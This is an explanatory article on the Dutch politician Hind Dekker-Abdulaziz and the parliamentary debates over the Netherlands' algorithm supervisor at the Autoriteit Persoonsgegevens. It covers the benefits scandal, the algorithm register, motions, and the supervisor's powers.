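# Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz and the Dutch supervisor for algorithms and AI

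## Why the Netherlands wanted an algorithm supervisor

Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz is a Dutch politician from Democrats 66 (D66), a liberal party. She was a municipal councillor in Utrecht and stood for the House of Representatives in March 2021, but she was number 28 on the D66 list and the party won 24 seats. She entered the House on 25 January 2022 because her party colleague Hans Vijlbrief had left his seat to join the fourth Rutte cabinet. She spoke for D66 on digital affairs, including the government's use of data and algorithms. At the November 2023 election D66 fell to nine seats, and Dekker-Abdulaziz, who was number 46 on its list, was not re-elected.

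When she arrived, the governing parties had just promised an "algorithm supervisor" (*algoritmetoezichthouder*), a public body to oversee the use of algorithms in decisions about people. The government gave the role to the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), which opened a small directorate for it in January 2023. People had already wanted such a body for several years because of a series of cases in which Dutch public bodies had used software to flag citizens as suspicious.

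### What "algorithm" means in this debate

The Dutch debate uses the word "algorithm" broadly. *Aandacht voor algoritmes* (2021), a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), defines an algorithm as a set of rules and instructions for a computer. A program that issues speeding fines fits that definition. It follows a rule that somebody wrote, and the same input always gives the same result. The software that calculates Dutch income-related benefits also fits the definition. In October 2022, the government told the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) that automated rules taken from the law calculate 15.8 billion euros in benefits a year for 5.7 million households.

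At the other end are models that score people, for instance on how likely they are to have committed fraud. Catholijn Jonker, a professor of artificial intelligence at Delft and Leiden, explained to senators how knowledge-based and self-learning systems differ, as recorded in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van drie deskundigenbijeenkomsten* (2021). A knowledge-based system contains rules written by people, so its makers know what is in it. A self-learning system finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to calculate a probability. People still choose which features count in classical machine learning, but in deep learning the machine selects them itself, and nobody can point to the part of the network that produced a given outcome.

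Jonker also told the senators why developers accept that loss of control. In an experiment around 1990, a team of thirty people spent three weeks writing down what pilots know, and their computer still could not fly a small aircraft. Another team connected a computer to the controls while a pilot flew, and within a day the computer could fly the aircraft.

"AI system" is a narrower term than "algorithm". The AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence, uses it only for systems that infer from their input how to produce an output such as a prediction or a decision. This excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A supervisor for algorithms therefore covers more than a supervisor for AI. The Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) saw good reason for this wider scope. Its *Algoritmes getoetst* argues that simple algorithms can have equally large consequences for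 citizens.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The childcare benefits affair did more than any other to make algorithms a political subject. Over many years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and reclaimed sums that many of them could not pay. From 2013 it selected applications for checking with a risk model that counted dual nationality and low income as signs of risk. In 2020 the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed that the authority had also kept secret blacklists for two decades, which mixed founded and unfounded fraud signals. People on the lists could not find out why they were there or defend themselves. The third Rutte cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

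The model chose whom to check, but officials caused the ruin by applying a harsh recovery law to small errors. But discrimination entered through the selection, and Amnesty International concentrated on that in "Xenophobic Machines", a report of October 2021. It concluded that using nationality as a risk factor amounted to racial profiling, and it called for a binding human rights assessment before any public body uses such a system. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), the record of a March 2022 debate that Dekker-Abdulaziz attended, the GroenLinks (Green Left) member Bouchallikh called Amnesty's report "devastating" and supported the binding assessment.

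Other government algorithms had also caused concern. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* recounts that in February 2020 a court found that the law behind SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud, infringed citizens' privacy to an unacceptable degree. Kees Verhoeven, who spoke for D66 on digital affairs before Dekker-Abdulaziz, listed more cases in a December 2020 debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2021). He said the probation service had tried to predict reoffending by postcode, and the police in Roermond had used algorithms with ethnicity and nationality among their features. After the parliamentary inquiry into the benefits scandal, members tabled several motions that linked the scandal to the rules on algorithms, and the Dutch government answered some of them in a letter of June 2021.

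### Who had asked for a supervisor

Much of the pressure came through motions. A motion is a short text in which members ask the government to do something, and on which the House votes. It carries political weight but is not law. Before the vote a minister gives the government's advice:

- "Left to the House" (*oordeel Kamer*) means that the government has no objection and will act on the request if a majority supports it.
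- "Advised against" (*ontraden*) means that the government wants the House to reject the motion, which a majority can adopt anyway.
- "Taken over" (*overgenomen*) means that the government accepts the request on the spot, so that no vote follows unless a member insists on one.

The member who tables a motion can also hold it over and bring it to a vote later.

That happened with the motion that began the supervisor's formal history. On 29 May 2019 Verhoeven and Van der Molen (2019), in *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Van der Molen*, asked for a guideline for government algorithms with possibly far-reaching consequences for civil rights, including an impact analysis of both the algorithm and its data. They also asked for a proposal for supervising the government's use of algorithms. Harry van der Molen belonged to the Christian Democratic CDA, which governed at the time with D66, the right-wing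 liberal VVD and the ChristenUnie. The House adopted the motion on 18 June. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Digitale Overheid* (2019), ten parties voted for it, from the Socialists to Geert Wilders's PVV. The VVD and the ChristenUnie did not, so the coalition was split.

Verhoeven told Computable, a Dutch IT trade publication, that he wanted a supervisor able to say no when the risk of discrimination was too great. He said he did not oppose algorithms in general, but objected that nobody was asking about this risk. In September 2019 he and Van der Molen submitted another motion, calling for mandatory reporting of far-reaching algorithms. They argued that the government did not have a clear picture of which algorithms its own organisations were using.

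The supervisor still did not exist by the debate of December 2020, and Verhoeven asked the ministers why the "algorithm watchdog" was making so little progress. He wanted one "with teeth". Nevin Özütok of GroenLinks took up proposals from Amnesty and asked for a specialised supervisor, a binding human rights assessment and a ban on self-learning algorithms in government tasks. Jan Middendorp of the VVD had written a policy paper on human control over algorithms about two years earlier, proposing enforceable supervision that would not destroy innovation. He now pressed the minister to have results ready for the coalition talks after the 2021 election.

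Two motions of 2021 moved the discussion from whether algorithms should be supervised to who could do it. In July, Snels and Kat (2021) observed in *Motie van de leden Snels en Kat* that the AP was responsible for guarding against discrimination by algorithms but seemed to have very limited capacity for it. They asked the cabinet to assess that capacity and consider extra money. On 28 October, Van Baarle (2021), of the party DENK, asked the government in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s.* to have algorithms checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness. He wanted existing supervisors, not a new body, to get a stronger watchdog role so that somebody would step in when an algorithm violated people's rights.

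### The coalition's promise

Seven weeks later, almost the same words became government policy. On 15 December 2021, the VVD, D66, the CDA and the ChristenUnie presented their coalition agreement, published as Rijksoverheid's *Coalitieakkoord 'Omzien naar elkaar, vooruitkijken naar de toekomst'* (2021). The coalition would ensure that algorithms "are checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness", and that an algorithm supervisor oversees this. The budget annex assigned the money to the AP. A year later, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (the interior ministry) repeated the passage on algorithms in a letter to the House, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022).

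The passage, as the ministry repeated it, lists the same three things to check for as Van Baarle's motion, but it leaves out his clause about stepping in and Verhoeven's idea of a supervisor who can say no. Members who had wanted quite different things could all interpret the promise as what they had wanted. Much of the later argument, including Dekker-Abdulaziz's part in it, was about what the government was obliged to build after using the word "supervisor".

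The AP was a practical choice because it already enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, and could fine organisations or order them to stop processing such data. The GDPR also limits decisions that computers make about people without human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. But it does not cover algorithms that use no personal data, which can also cause harm.

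Sectoral supervisors also oversee algorithms used in areas such as finance, media, telecoms and consumer markets. They know their sectors far better than a privacy regulator does, so the VVD member Rajkowski argued in the March 2022 debate that the AP should not supervise algorithms alone. She asked the state secretary for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, whether the informal cooperation between supervisors could become more formal.

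The EU was also preparing new rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The act places the heaviest duties on systems that pose a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it requires each member state to name authorities to enforce it. The Dutch set up their supervisor before the text of the act was final, although the act would give the supervisor much of its work.

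### What the Court of Audit found in nine algorithms

The case for supervision rested mostly on scandals until 18 May 2022, when the Netherlands Court of Audit published a more systematic study, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*. The auditors used a risk analysis to select nine algorithms at nine government organisations and tested each against a framework of basic requirements. They had drawn up the framework in 2021, in consultation with many public bodies, because the government had none. The requirements range from privacy law to ordinary IT controls, such as who has access to a system.

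Some of the nine algorithms only supported officials, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), for example by getting traffic fines to the right address or checking whether a foreign national was already registered in the country. Others partly automated decisions, such as awarding housing benefit.

Six of the nine algorithms failed at least one requirement. Computable reported that the shortcomings varied by case: weak control over an algorithm's performance or effects, possible bias, and the risk of data leaks or unauthorised access. The algorithms of the police, the migration directorate at the justice ministry and the national office for identity data fell short on several points. The auditors had picked their cases by risk, so the results cannot be used to estimate how many government algorithms fail,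 but they do show serious gaps in systems already in daily use sixteen months after a cabinet had resigned over the benefits scandal.

The most contested result concerned the Crime Anticipation System, which the police use to decide where to send officers to counter burglary, vandalism and drug dealing. The auditors found too little ongoing checking for bias. The minister told the Tweede Kamer in 2022 that the system's design limited how far it could reinforce any existing police bias. The government also objected that the auditors had assessed the police under the GDPR, although a separate act governs police data, and that nobody could tell how the system would have scored under that act. The objection about the GDPR affects the privacy score but not the finding on bias.

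The auditors also saw drawbacks in switching an algorithm off. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### Two instruments that few organisations used

Besides a supervisor, the government relied on two instruments that public bodies were to apply themselves. The algorithm register, launched in December 2022, is a public website where these bodies describe the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Rotterdam already had their own registers. The human rights assessment, known by its Dutch abbreviation IAMA, is a structured set of questions about how an algorithm affects fundamental rights. The government told the Tweede Kamer in 2021 that the assessment was meant to help public bodies identify and reduce risks to those rights while developing a system.

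Government organisations were slow to adopt both the register and the human rights assessment. In a February 2023 debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), Bouchallikh pointed out that central government had registered fewer than 30 algorithms, while the Court of Audit had counted at least 86. She added that no organisation had yet carried out a human rights assessment, although the House had asked for them to be compulsory. Dekker-Abdulaziz later won a large majority for a motion to make both instruments compulsory for new high-risk algorithms in central government, as Computable reported. Even so, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that only 5 per cent of the 433 AI systems that 70 organisations reported using or having used were in the register. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had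 not weighed the opportunities against the risks.

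## What Dekker-Abdulaziz asked for in parliament

Dekker-Abdulaziz had been in the House for eight weeks when she questioned Van Huffelen about the promised supervisor on 22 March 2022. She wanted it to start quickly and to have a task set out in law. Less than a year later the supervisor existed, and she asked how far its role would reach and what it could do.

### March 2022: a watchdog, an assessment and a register

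In her speech that day, which the Tweede Kamer recorded, she said that politicians had a duty to protect digital civil rights, so a quick start for the "algorithm watchdog" was very important to D66. By law, the watchdog had to ensure that algorithms were checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, the three points from the coalition agreement. She asked for a timetable. She did not say whose algorithms she meant or what should happen to an organisation that failed the check.

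Bouchallikh had just argued for a binding human rights assessment, and Dekker-Abdulaziz wanted it to become the standard for Dutch policy. She asked whether it would apply to every digitalisation project, what would happen to a project that failed, and why anyone would go ahead with such a project anyway. The assessment is only advisory unless the last two questions are answered.

She also said the algorithm register should show which data an algorithm uses, what conditions it applies, what it means for people, whether it leads to a decision, and on what basis. Such an entry would be much more useful to someone who has lost a benefit than a bare list of systems.

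The three instruments fit together, although she did not present them as one scheme. The assessment makes an organisation ask, before it starts, whether it should use an algorithm and what harm could follow. But the organisation is judging its own plan and has reasons to be lenient. Registration lets outsiders see which algorithms an organisation uses and whether it did the assessment. Outsiders cannot force it to change anything, so a supervisor with legal powers has to step in when an organisation skips the assessment or ignores the result.

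### January 2023: "We are not there yet"

On 25 January 2023 Dekker-Abdulaziz chaired a committee debate on AI and also spoke for her party. The committee discussed the cabinet's response to a report by the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the government on long-term questions. Van Weerdenburg of the PVV dismissed the response as window dressing. According to the Tweede Kamer, Dekker-Abdulaziz interrupted her from the chair to point out that the cabinet had just launched a supervisor and a register. "We are not there yet, but we are somewhere," she said. Van Weerdenburg conceded that this was the only item that counted as action.

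Dekker-Abdulaziz was less satisfied in her own speech. She described a student who could not sit an online exam because her skin colour kept the camera from recognising her, and asked whether the government shared her worry that AI was carrying existing inequality into the online world. She pointed out that nobody yet knew when the register would become compulsory, and asked for a date.

She also asked again for a centre to bring together expertise on AI, which the WRR had recommended and the cabinet had already rejected in writing. She said she hoped for some movement, but did not commit to a motion. Micky Adriaansens, the minister of economic affairs, replied that existing arrangements were enough, including the AP's new directorate for coordinating work on algorithms, which had barely started. Two months later Van Weerdenburg tabled a motion for such a centre. The Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige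 intelligentie* records that Adriaansens advised against it on much the same grounds.

In the January debate Dekker-Abdulaziz also asked whether the AI Act would penalise a member state that wanted to protect human rights better than the others. Adriaansens thought that stricter national rules would harm the Netherlands in the long run, and preferred to persuade other countries to move in the same direction. Dekker-Abdulaziz agreed that Europe should have the best rules, but asked what a country could do if an insurer's AI excluded people. Adriaansens answered that the national supervisor could intervene and could raise the case in the AI Board, a European body meant to harmonise how countries apply the act.

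### The position of 15 February 2023

Three weeks later the same committee debated the government's own algorithms. Dekker-Abdulaziz called them a double-edged sword, because they save time but carry risks when officials use them wrongly. D66 was pleased that Van Huffelen was carrying out the coalition agreement. Dekker-Abdulaziz said a supervisor for government algorithms could contribute to transparency for citizens and encourage cooperation within existing structures.

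She then set a limit. D66 assumed that the new supervisor would concern itself "exclusively" with central government, and not with companies or lower governments, as the Tweede Kamer recorded. She followed this with a series of questions:

- Would the AP in its new role be more of a consultative body or an executive supervisor?
- Would it react to harm, or could it act beforehand?
- How would it relate to the sectoral supervisors, and could it impose its view on them?
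- Did fines belong to the new role, given the three goals in the government's plan for the supervisor?
- When would the House hear whether new legislation was necessary, and would it follow the EU regulation?

Van Huffelen replied that the AP could already investigate and impose fines where an algorithm processed personal data. She did not adopt the limit to central government, and spoke of building a system of supervision for both the public and private sectors.

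In this debate, Dekker-Abdulaziz accepted the AP as the supervisor and wanted to know what it would be able to do. She did not call for a new stand-alone authority. Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party (SP), however, suggested that the Court of Audit might be a more logical choice.

Dekker-Abdulaziz gave a reason for limiting the register but no separate one for limiting the supervisor. She said sectoral supervisors should keep watching the algorithms in their own sectors, because a register that took on too much would become an unmanageable mass of data. The same practical argument could apply to a small new directorate.

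But the limit would have left out some of the most contested cases. On 28 March 2023 Leijten said that an algorithm Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud gave high scores to single women on benefits who also had another nationality, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*. The limit would have excluded Rotterdam because it is a lower government, and the insurer from the January debate because it is a company. Dekker-Abdulaziz wanted to limit only the AP's new role, so the AP could still use its GDPR powers against either of them. Sectoral supervisors and, in time, the AI Act would also cover companies.

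Dekker-Abdulaziz and Leijten were also the committee's rapporteurs on the ministries' search for discriminatory data and algorithms in their own systems, which the House had demanded after the benefits scandal. Van Huffelen planned to have the government's internal audit service check the results. In the February debate, Leijten objected that this service also advised ministries on setting up their systems, and offered that she and Dekker-Abdulaziz would suggest someone else to do it. Van Huffelen promised to take no irreversible steps before they had done so.

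### Pressing for a compulsory register

Dekker-Abdulaziz was disappointed that so few public bodies were filling the register voluntarily. Van Huffelen promised to urge her fellow ministers to take part. Dekker-Abdulaziz answered that D66 would rather oblige the government to use the register, and asked whether that could happen before the AI Act or alongside it. Van Huffelen agreed that the register had to become compulsory but warned that legislation takes time. Dekker-Abdulaziz then asked whether Van Huffelen had at least given her colleagues a deadline, since otherwise she would "keep waiting". Van Huffelen wanted central government to finish its entries by the end of 2023 and promised to tell the House before the summer about a possible obligation.

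Dekker-Abdulaziz wanted the register to inform anyone who had to deal with a central government algorithm, but Van Huffelen told the Tweede Kamer that it was mainly for researchers and interest groups, and that people without training could not easily use it. Ordinary citizens would get their explanation through a change to the General Administrative Law Act, which would require public bodies to make clear when an algorithm had played a part in a decision. Dekker-Abdulaziz welcomed that change and asked when the bill would reach the Tweede Kamer, but Van Huffelen could not give a date because the bill was not hers.

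### What counts as "high-risk"

An obligation to register high-risk algorithms needs a clear definition of "high-risk". In the February debate, Van Baarle repeatedly asked Van Huffelen to define the term and to say how many such algorithms the government used. Van Huffelen referred to the draft AI Act and described systems that process personal data and could endanger fundamental rights, health or safety. This would include an algorithm that decides who qualifies for a benefit, but not one that controls a lift. Van Baarle called this arbitrary. Van Huffelen admitted that the government did not yet have a complete count.

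On 28 March Van Baarle and Barbara Kathmann of the Labour Party (PvdA) tabled a motion asking the government to set a concrete definition of high-risk algorithms, list all those it used and put them in the register. Dekker-Abdulaziz agreed that a good definition was necessary. But the EU was still working on its own, and she asked Van Baarle whether he agreed that the Dutch definition should match it, so that the Netherlands would not start inventing other things.

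Van Baarle said that it depended on what the EU came up with. He had seen that the draft used a list of sectors, and he doubted whether it would catch all discrimination. He suggested that the Netherlands could perhaps go somewhat further in its own guidelines for public bodies, but said he did not have a ready answer.

Van Huffelen sided with Dekker-Abdulaziz and advised against the motion. She told the Tweede Kamer that many algorithms used in the Netherlands come from abroad, so a European definition would work better than a Dutch one. Van Baarle asked how she could reject a national definition before she knew the final European text. She answered that a list already existed and that the Netherlands had helped to shape it, but that it would be important to keep checking whether it was complete.

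A single definition lets public bodies and software suppliers work with one set of categories, and it saves the government from rewriting its rules when the EU law takes effect. But Van Baarle's doubt was also reasonable, and the act as adopted strengthens it. A Dutch register that copied the EU category exactly would miss software that only follows rules written by people, however much harm those rules do.

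Dekker-Abdulaziz knew the European category had limits. In February she had told Van Huffelen that, according to experts she had spoken to, the algorithms social media platforms use to recommend posts would not count as high-risk, which worried her. Van Huffelen replied that another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covered them. Other laws can cover some of the algorithms the category leaves out, but a common definition does not guarantee that they will.

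### The motions of 28 March 2023

Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled three motions that evening, in two short debates held one after the other.

The first motion, no. 985, was about who inside the government can see personal data. It grew out of her complaint in February that the state was a greedy collector of data. Van Huffelen had objected to that description, and Dekker-Abdulaziz had answered that the Court of Audit had found the police collecting more than they needed. The motion stated that access control had been inadequate for six of the nine algorithms in the Court's audit. It asked for a compulsory check, before public bodies collect and process personal data, that only people who need the data can access it. Leijten asked whether this would also apply to the national population register, and Dekker-Abdulaziz said that it would as far as D66 was concerned.

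Van Huffelen took the motion over, so no vote followed. She did so on the grounds that it supported existing policy, since the GDPR and the government's security standards already required strict control of access. Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked for a new compulsory step because public bodies were not making enough use of the existing instruments, so Van Huffelen conceded little by accepting the request on the basis of rules that already existed.

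Motion no. 986 asked the government to consider how it could encourage new scientific research on AI safety, for instance through the research council NWO. It used the English term "AI alignment", which it defined as developing AI in accordance with human norms and values. Alignment research studies how to build systems that reliably behave as people intend, whereas a supervisor can check whether an organisation follows the rules. The idea already had support outside D66. In the January debate, Rajkowski of the VVD had raised "value alignment", speaking on that point for the Party for the Animals as well.

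Van Huffelen left the decision on the motion to the Tweede Kamer. The government could easily accept it, since it set no budget or deadline. Some public money was already going to related work. In January, Adriaansens had told the Tweede Kamer about a long-term programme on reliable and explainable AI, to which NWO was contributing 25 million euros and her ministry 7.5 million.

Dekker-Abdulaziz put forward the third motion, no. 998, in the debate on AI. She argued that the Netherlands was not prepared for the effects of AI and that the government's 2019 action plan was far out of date. She mentioned fraud in education and chatbots that could replace human thinking at work, but also gains for the economy. She asked for a single vision on the use, potential and risks of new AI products such as generative AI, which produces text or images. Adriaansens called this a very good idea and left the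 decision on the motion to the House, according to the Tweede Kamer. Motion no. 1003, which she put forward with Rajkowski, helped start the government's vision on generative AI.

### Whether a register works without enforcement

Participation in the register was voluntary during its first months. By February 2023 it contained 109 algorithms, most of them from outside central government. The figures caused confusion in parliament. On 28 March, after Van Baarle mentioned 28 algorithms, Rahimi of the VVD asked whether there was a second register.

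The entries were also incomplete. When Bouchallikh complained that no organisation had carried out a human rights assessment, Van Huffelen replied that several had, including the tax authority and the agency that collects fines, but that they had not yet recorded this in the register. If Van Huffelen was right, the register made the government look worse than it was, and readers could not tell whether an organisation had skipped the assessment or just not recorded it.

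Marieke Koekkoek of Volt, a pro-European party, therefore wanted an enforceable obligation. She proposed putting a short provision into law immediately and setting out the details later in a government decree, so that the Netherlands would not have to wait for the AI Act. Van Baarle and Kathmann asked in a motion for compulsory registration of all high-risk algorithms before the end of 2023. Van Huffelen advised against the motion. She told the Tweede Kamer that the government still had to decide what belonged in the register, and that she would rely mainly on voluntary cooperation for the time being.

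Later in 2023, Dekker-Abdulaziz asked in motion 36 360 VI no. 14 for compulsory registration and a human rights assessment, but only for new high-risk algorithms in central government. This limit kept the burden small and meant that organisations would do the assessment while they could still change their plans. The motion did not cover municipal algorithms or those already in use, which had caused the scandals.

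Her motion passed by a large majority, but that did not make it law. In 2024, after more than a year of encouragement, the Court of Audit found that most AI systems were still unregistered. Its count included older systems and systems without a high risk, so it does not show how many organisations ignored the motion. As long as no law required registration, the AP could not fine an organisation for leaving an algorithm out of the register, though it could act against one that used personal data unlawfully.

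## What the AP's algorithm directorate does and which powers it has

In February 2023, Dekker-Abdulaziz asked whether the AP would be a consultative body or an executive supervisor. It became both, in different parts of the organisation. The algorithm coordination directorate (DCA) studies risks and brings supervisors together, but it cannot issue orders. The AP issues orders and fines through its ordinary enforcement of the GDPR.

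### How the role took shape

The coalition parties had already assigned the money to the AP, so the interior ministry only had to work out what the new supervisor would do. It asked the consultancy Privacy Company for advice. Nas and Ouburg (2022), in *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht*, described four scenarios for 2023, each more ambitious than the one before:

- The supervisor improves cooperation between existing supervisors, analyses where their work leaves gaps, and helps them agree on what the rules mean.
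- It opens a desk for questions, complaints and reports of problems.
- It builds up expertise through shared courses, a new training programme and internships at other supervisors.
- It informs the public through a website with a database of Dutch cases.

Nas and Ouburg counted at least 22 supervisors whose work already involved algorithms. Some of their fields overlapped, some uses of algorithms were covered by no supervisor, and nobody analysed complaints that concerned several fields. Whichever option the ministry chose, Nas and Ouburg wanted the new supervisor to strengthen cooperation and support the other supervisors. It would leave their existing powers unchanged and pass complaints on to the right authority. It would focus on public bodies, but without the strict limit to central government that Dekker-Abdulaziz later assumed.

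They warned that the extra money would not visibly improve supervision in the first year, because it would go mainly to knowledge and cooperation. From 2024 the supervisor could also investigate which organisations had skipped a human rights assessment or failed to register an algorithm. But most of the later activities needed new policy rules or legislation, and the first subject listed for legislation was the supervisor's own powers. The ministry therefore knew before the directorate opened that parliament would have to pass a law to give the directorate any powers of its own.

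The AP, where Nas had worked for twelve years, commented on several drafts of the advice. She and Ouburg did not interview staff at the other supervisors, but some of those supervisors took part in expert sessions where the ministry tested a summary of the scenarios.

Van Huffelen sent her design note to the House on 22 December 2022. It gave the supervisor three goals: spotting risks across sectors, strengthening cooperation, and reaching shared interpretations of the rules. These goals closely match the first and least ambitious scenario. She reasoned that the supervisor could not solve every problem itself with the means available, so it had to build on the existing supervisors.

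The justice ministry funds the AP, but the interior ministry commissions its algorithm work and sets the policy direction for that work, even though the interior ministry is itself responsible for some government algorithms.

### The three tasks

The directorate's best-known product is a report on the risks of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands, which the AP has published twice a year since 2023. It covers both companies and public bodies. For the February 2025 edition, the AP tested chatbot apps that offer friendship or help with mental health, and found that some gave harmful answers to users in a crisis. The AP also warns about individual industries. In October 2026 it pointed to possible risks at debt collection agencies, which increasingly use algorithms and AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026). Such warnings are not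 binding, but the AP could investigate debt collectors under the GDPR because they work with personal data.

The AP and the supervisors for consumer markets, financial markets and media had already set up a joint platform for digital supervision in 2021. The directorate was meant to extend such contacts to the national inspectorates and to bodies such as the human rights institute. Cooperation matters when one algorithm falls under several laws. If an insurer's model turns away certain customers, the financial supervisor can examine how the insurer treats them and the AP can examine how it uses their data, but neither can assess the whole case alone.

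In the February 2023 debate, Kathmann asked what would happen if another supervisor refused to cooperate, and whether there was an "escalation ladder", a fixed series of steps for settling such a conflict. Van Huffelen had none to offer. She told the Tweede Kamer that broader supervision of algorithms had no legal basis yet, but that the supervisors had agreed among themselves to develop common standards. She was willing to give more detail in writing about how that worked.

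The work on shared interpretations has the same weakness. Van Huffelen said the AP could impose its own interpretation where personal data were concerned, but had to reach agreement with the other supervisors in their fields. The AP has therefore made the most progress on the GDPR. In 2025 it consulted organisations on guidance about "meaningful human intervention". To stay within the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, many organisations have an employee approve the computer's proposal. The guidance covers when that employee is really making a decision and when they are only signing off on the result.

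### What the AP can enforce

The AP has much stronger powers under the GDPR. It can demand information and enter an organisation's premises. It can warn an organisation that a plan is likely to break the law, reprimand it for a violation, order it to change how it processes personal data, or ban the processing temporarily or permanently. The maximum fine for the most serious violations is 20 million euros or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

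Dutch law lets the AP fine public bodies too. It fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros in 2021 over the childcare benefits affair and 3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. It also fined the foreign ministry 565,000 euros in 2022 for poor security in its visa system.

The AP can inspect algorithms that the public cannot. When Kathmann said that some algorithms were closed to the public, Van Huffelen answered that the supervisor could always inspect them, even those of the police. The GDPR does not apply to police data, but the AP supervises them under separate rules, as Nas and Ouburg also noted. Leijten was therefore wrong to claim in the same debate that the AP did not supervise police data.

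The AP can use its powers only where somebody processes personal data, and it usually does so after an algorithm is already running. Evert Jan Slootweg of the CDA asked whether the AP had to check new algorithms before they were used. Van Huffelen said no, and did not expect the supervisor to get that role, since it would then have to issue a kind of quality mark. The GDPR does require an organisation to consult the AP beforehand if its own privacy assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce, but an organisation that underestimates the risk will not come to the AP.

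### One case, step by step: the student finance agency

The case of DUO, the government agency that pays student grants, shows how these powers work in practice. Students who live away from their parents used to get a higher grant, and for about a decade DUO used an algorithm to help choose whose address to check. It gave higher risk scores to students in vocational education, younger students and those who lived close to their parents. None of these features refers to origin, but students with a migration background more often attend vocational education and live near their parents, so DUO checked them more often.

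*Detection.* Journalists discovered the problem and reported in June 2023 that students accused of fraud with the grant very often had a migration background. The directorate was then half a year old. It could have described the risk in its report or alerted the AP's investigators, but DUO had no legal duty to register the algorithm, so the directorate had no reliable way of knowing about it.

The AP could demand DUO's data and its reasons for choosing these features. In November 2024 it concluded that the algorithm had been discriminatory and therefore unlawful, because DUO had no objective justification for treating these groups of students differently. The GDPR, a privacy law, covers such discrimination because it requires organisations to process personal data lawfully and fairly.

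The AP could have banned the processing, but it did not need to because the education minister had suspended the algorithm soon after the journalists' reports. The AP's conclusion came more than a year later and mattered mostly for the students, whose fines and reclaimed grants the government decided to repay.

In April 2023 the newspaper *NRC* and the journalists' collective Lighthouse Reports revealed that the foreign ministry had been scoring visa applicants on features such as nationality, gender and age. The ministry's data protection officer had already objected.

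Suppose DUO had used no data about individual students, but had ranked neighbourhoods by public statistics and sent inspectors to the highest-ranked ones. Students with a migration background could still have received more visits. The AP could act once DUO opened a particular student's file, but it would have a weak basis for challenging the ranking itself. The directorate could describe the problem and look for another supervisor with the power to act. If there were none, a student would have to go to court, or the House would have to press the minister.

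### "A supervisor that does not supervise"

Members of the House saw this weakness from the start. In the debate of 15 February 2023, Van Baarle said he was glad the supervisor was coming but disappointed in its role, because it was "a supervisor that does not supervise". He said it would direct and consult, but he wanted it to enter organisations and companies, have them open their drawers and computers, and check what they were doing.

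Slootweg thought the new body was perhaps more of an "expertise centre" than a supervisor of all algorithms that affect society. Still, he found the first steps reasonable and wanted to use the coming period to give the supervisor as much power as possible. But he wondered whether any supervisor could work properly before parliament had laid down in law how and where public bodies may use algorithms. Otherwise, it could only judge afterwards whether an organisation had correctly turned the existing rules into software.

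Leijten took up Slootweg's term and drew a harsher conclusion. She thought choosing the AP was itself a problem, because the choice would determine what the supervisor could do later. She recalled that the House had given the organisation compensating victims of the benefits scandal time to prove itself, and that three years later people argued too much energy had gone into it to change course. She also doubted that the AP could cope, since it had been short of staff and money for years and kept getting new tasks. She feared that in three years the House would have built a structure and still have no supervision.

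Her alternative was the Court of Audit, which already examined the inside of algorithms. Its audit of nine government algorithms supports her on this point. But the Court of Audit cannot fine an organisation or order it to stop, so it would have needed new powers as much as the directorate did. In May 2025 the Court criticised an algorithm used by the benefits service. The service uses it to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and offers them a personal adviser. The auditors worried that colleagues who look for misuse could read the advisers' notes. In December 2026 the service was still using the algorithm and had not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

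Van Huffelen rejected the term "expertise centre". She said the AP had two roles, and that in one of them it had all the enforcement powers members were asking for and had already used them against the tax authority. This was true of the AP, but the critics were talking about the new directorate, and she did not claim that it had such powers. The AP already had these powers before 2023, so her answer did not show what the new role added.

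Leijten pressed her on it, saying that the AP could not check whether an algorithm was safe, whether it respected human rights or whether too many people had access to it, and that it could not take an algorithm offline. This was too broad, because when an algorithm uses personal data, the GDPR covers security and access, and the AP can ban the processing. Leijten's objection holds for algorithms that don't use personal data, and for the question of whether the government should use an algorithm for a particular purpose at all.

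### Motion no. 988

On 28 March Leijten turned her criticism into a motion. She stated in it that the AP was not an algorithm supervisor but would have to function as an "expertise centre", and that Van Huffelen herself was tempering expectations because of the limited means. She asked the government to organise and equip the AP so that it could supervise what algorithms contain, how they work and how organisations use them. Her reasons concerned algorithms within government, so the motion did not conflict with the limit Dekker-Abdulaziz had wanted, at least for companies. Dekker-Abdulaziz did not comment on it during the debate. Kathmann said she would support motions for a supervisor with stronger powers.

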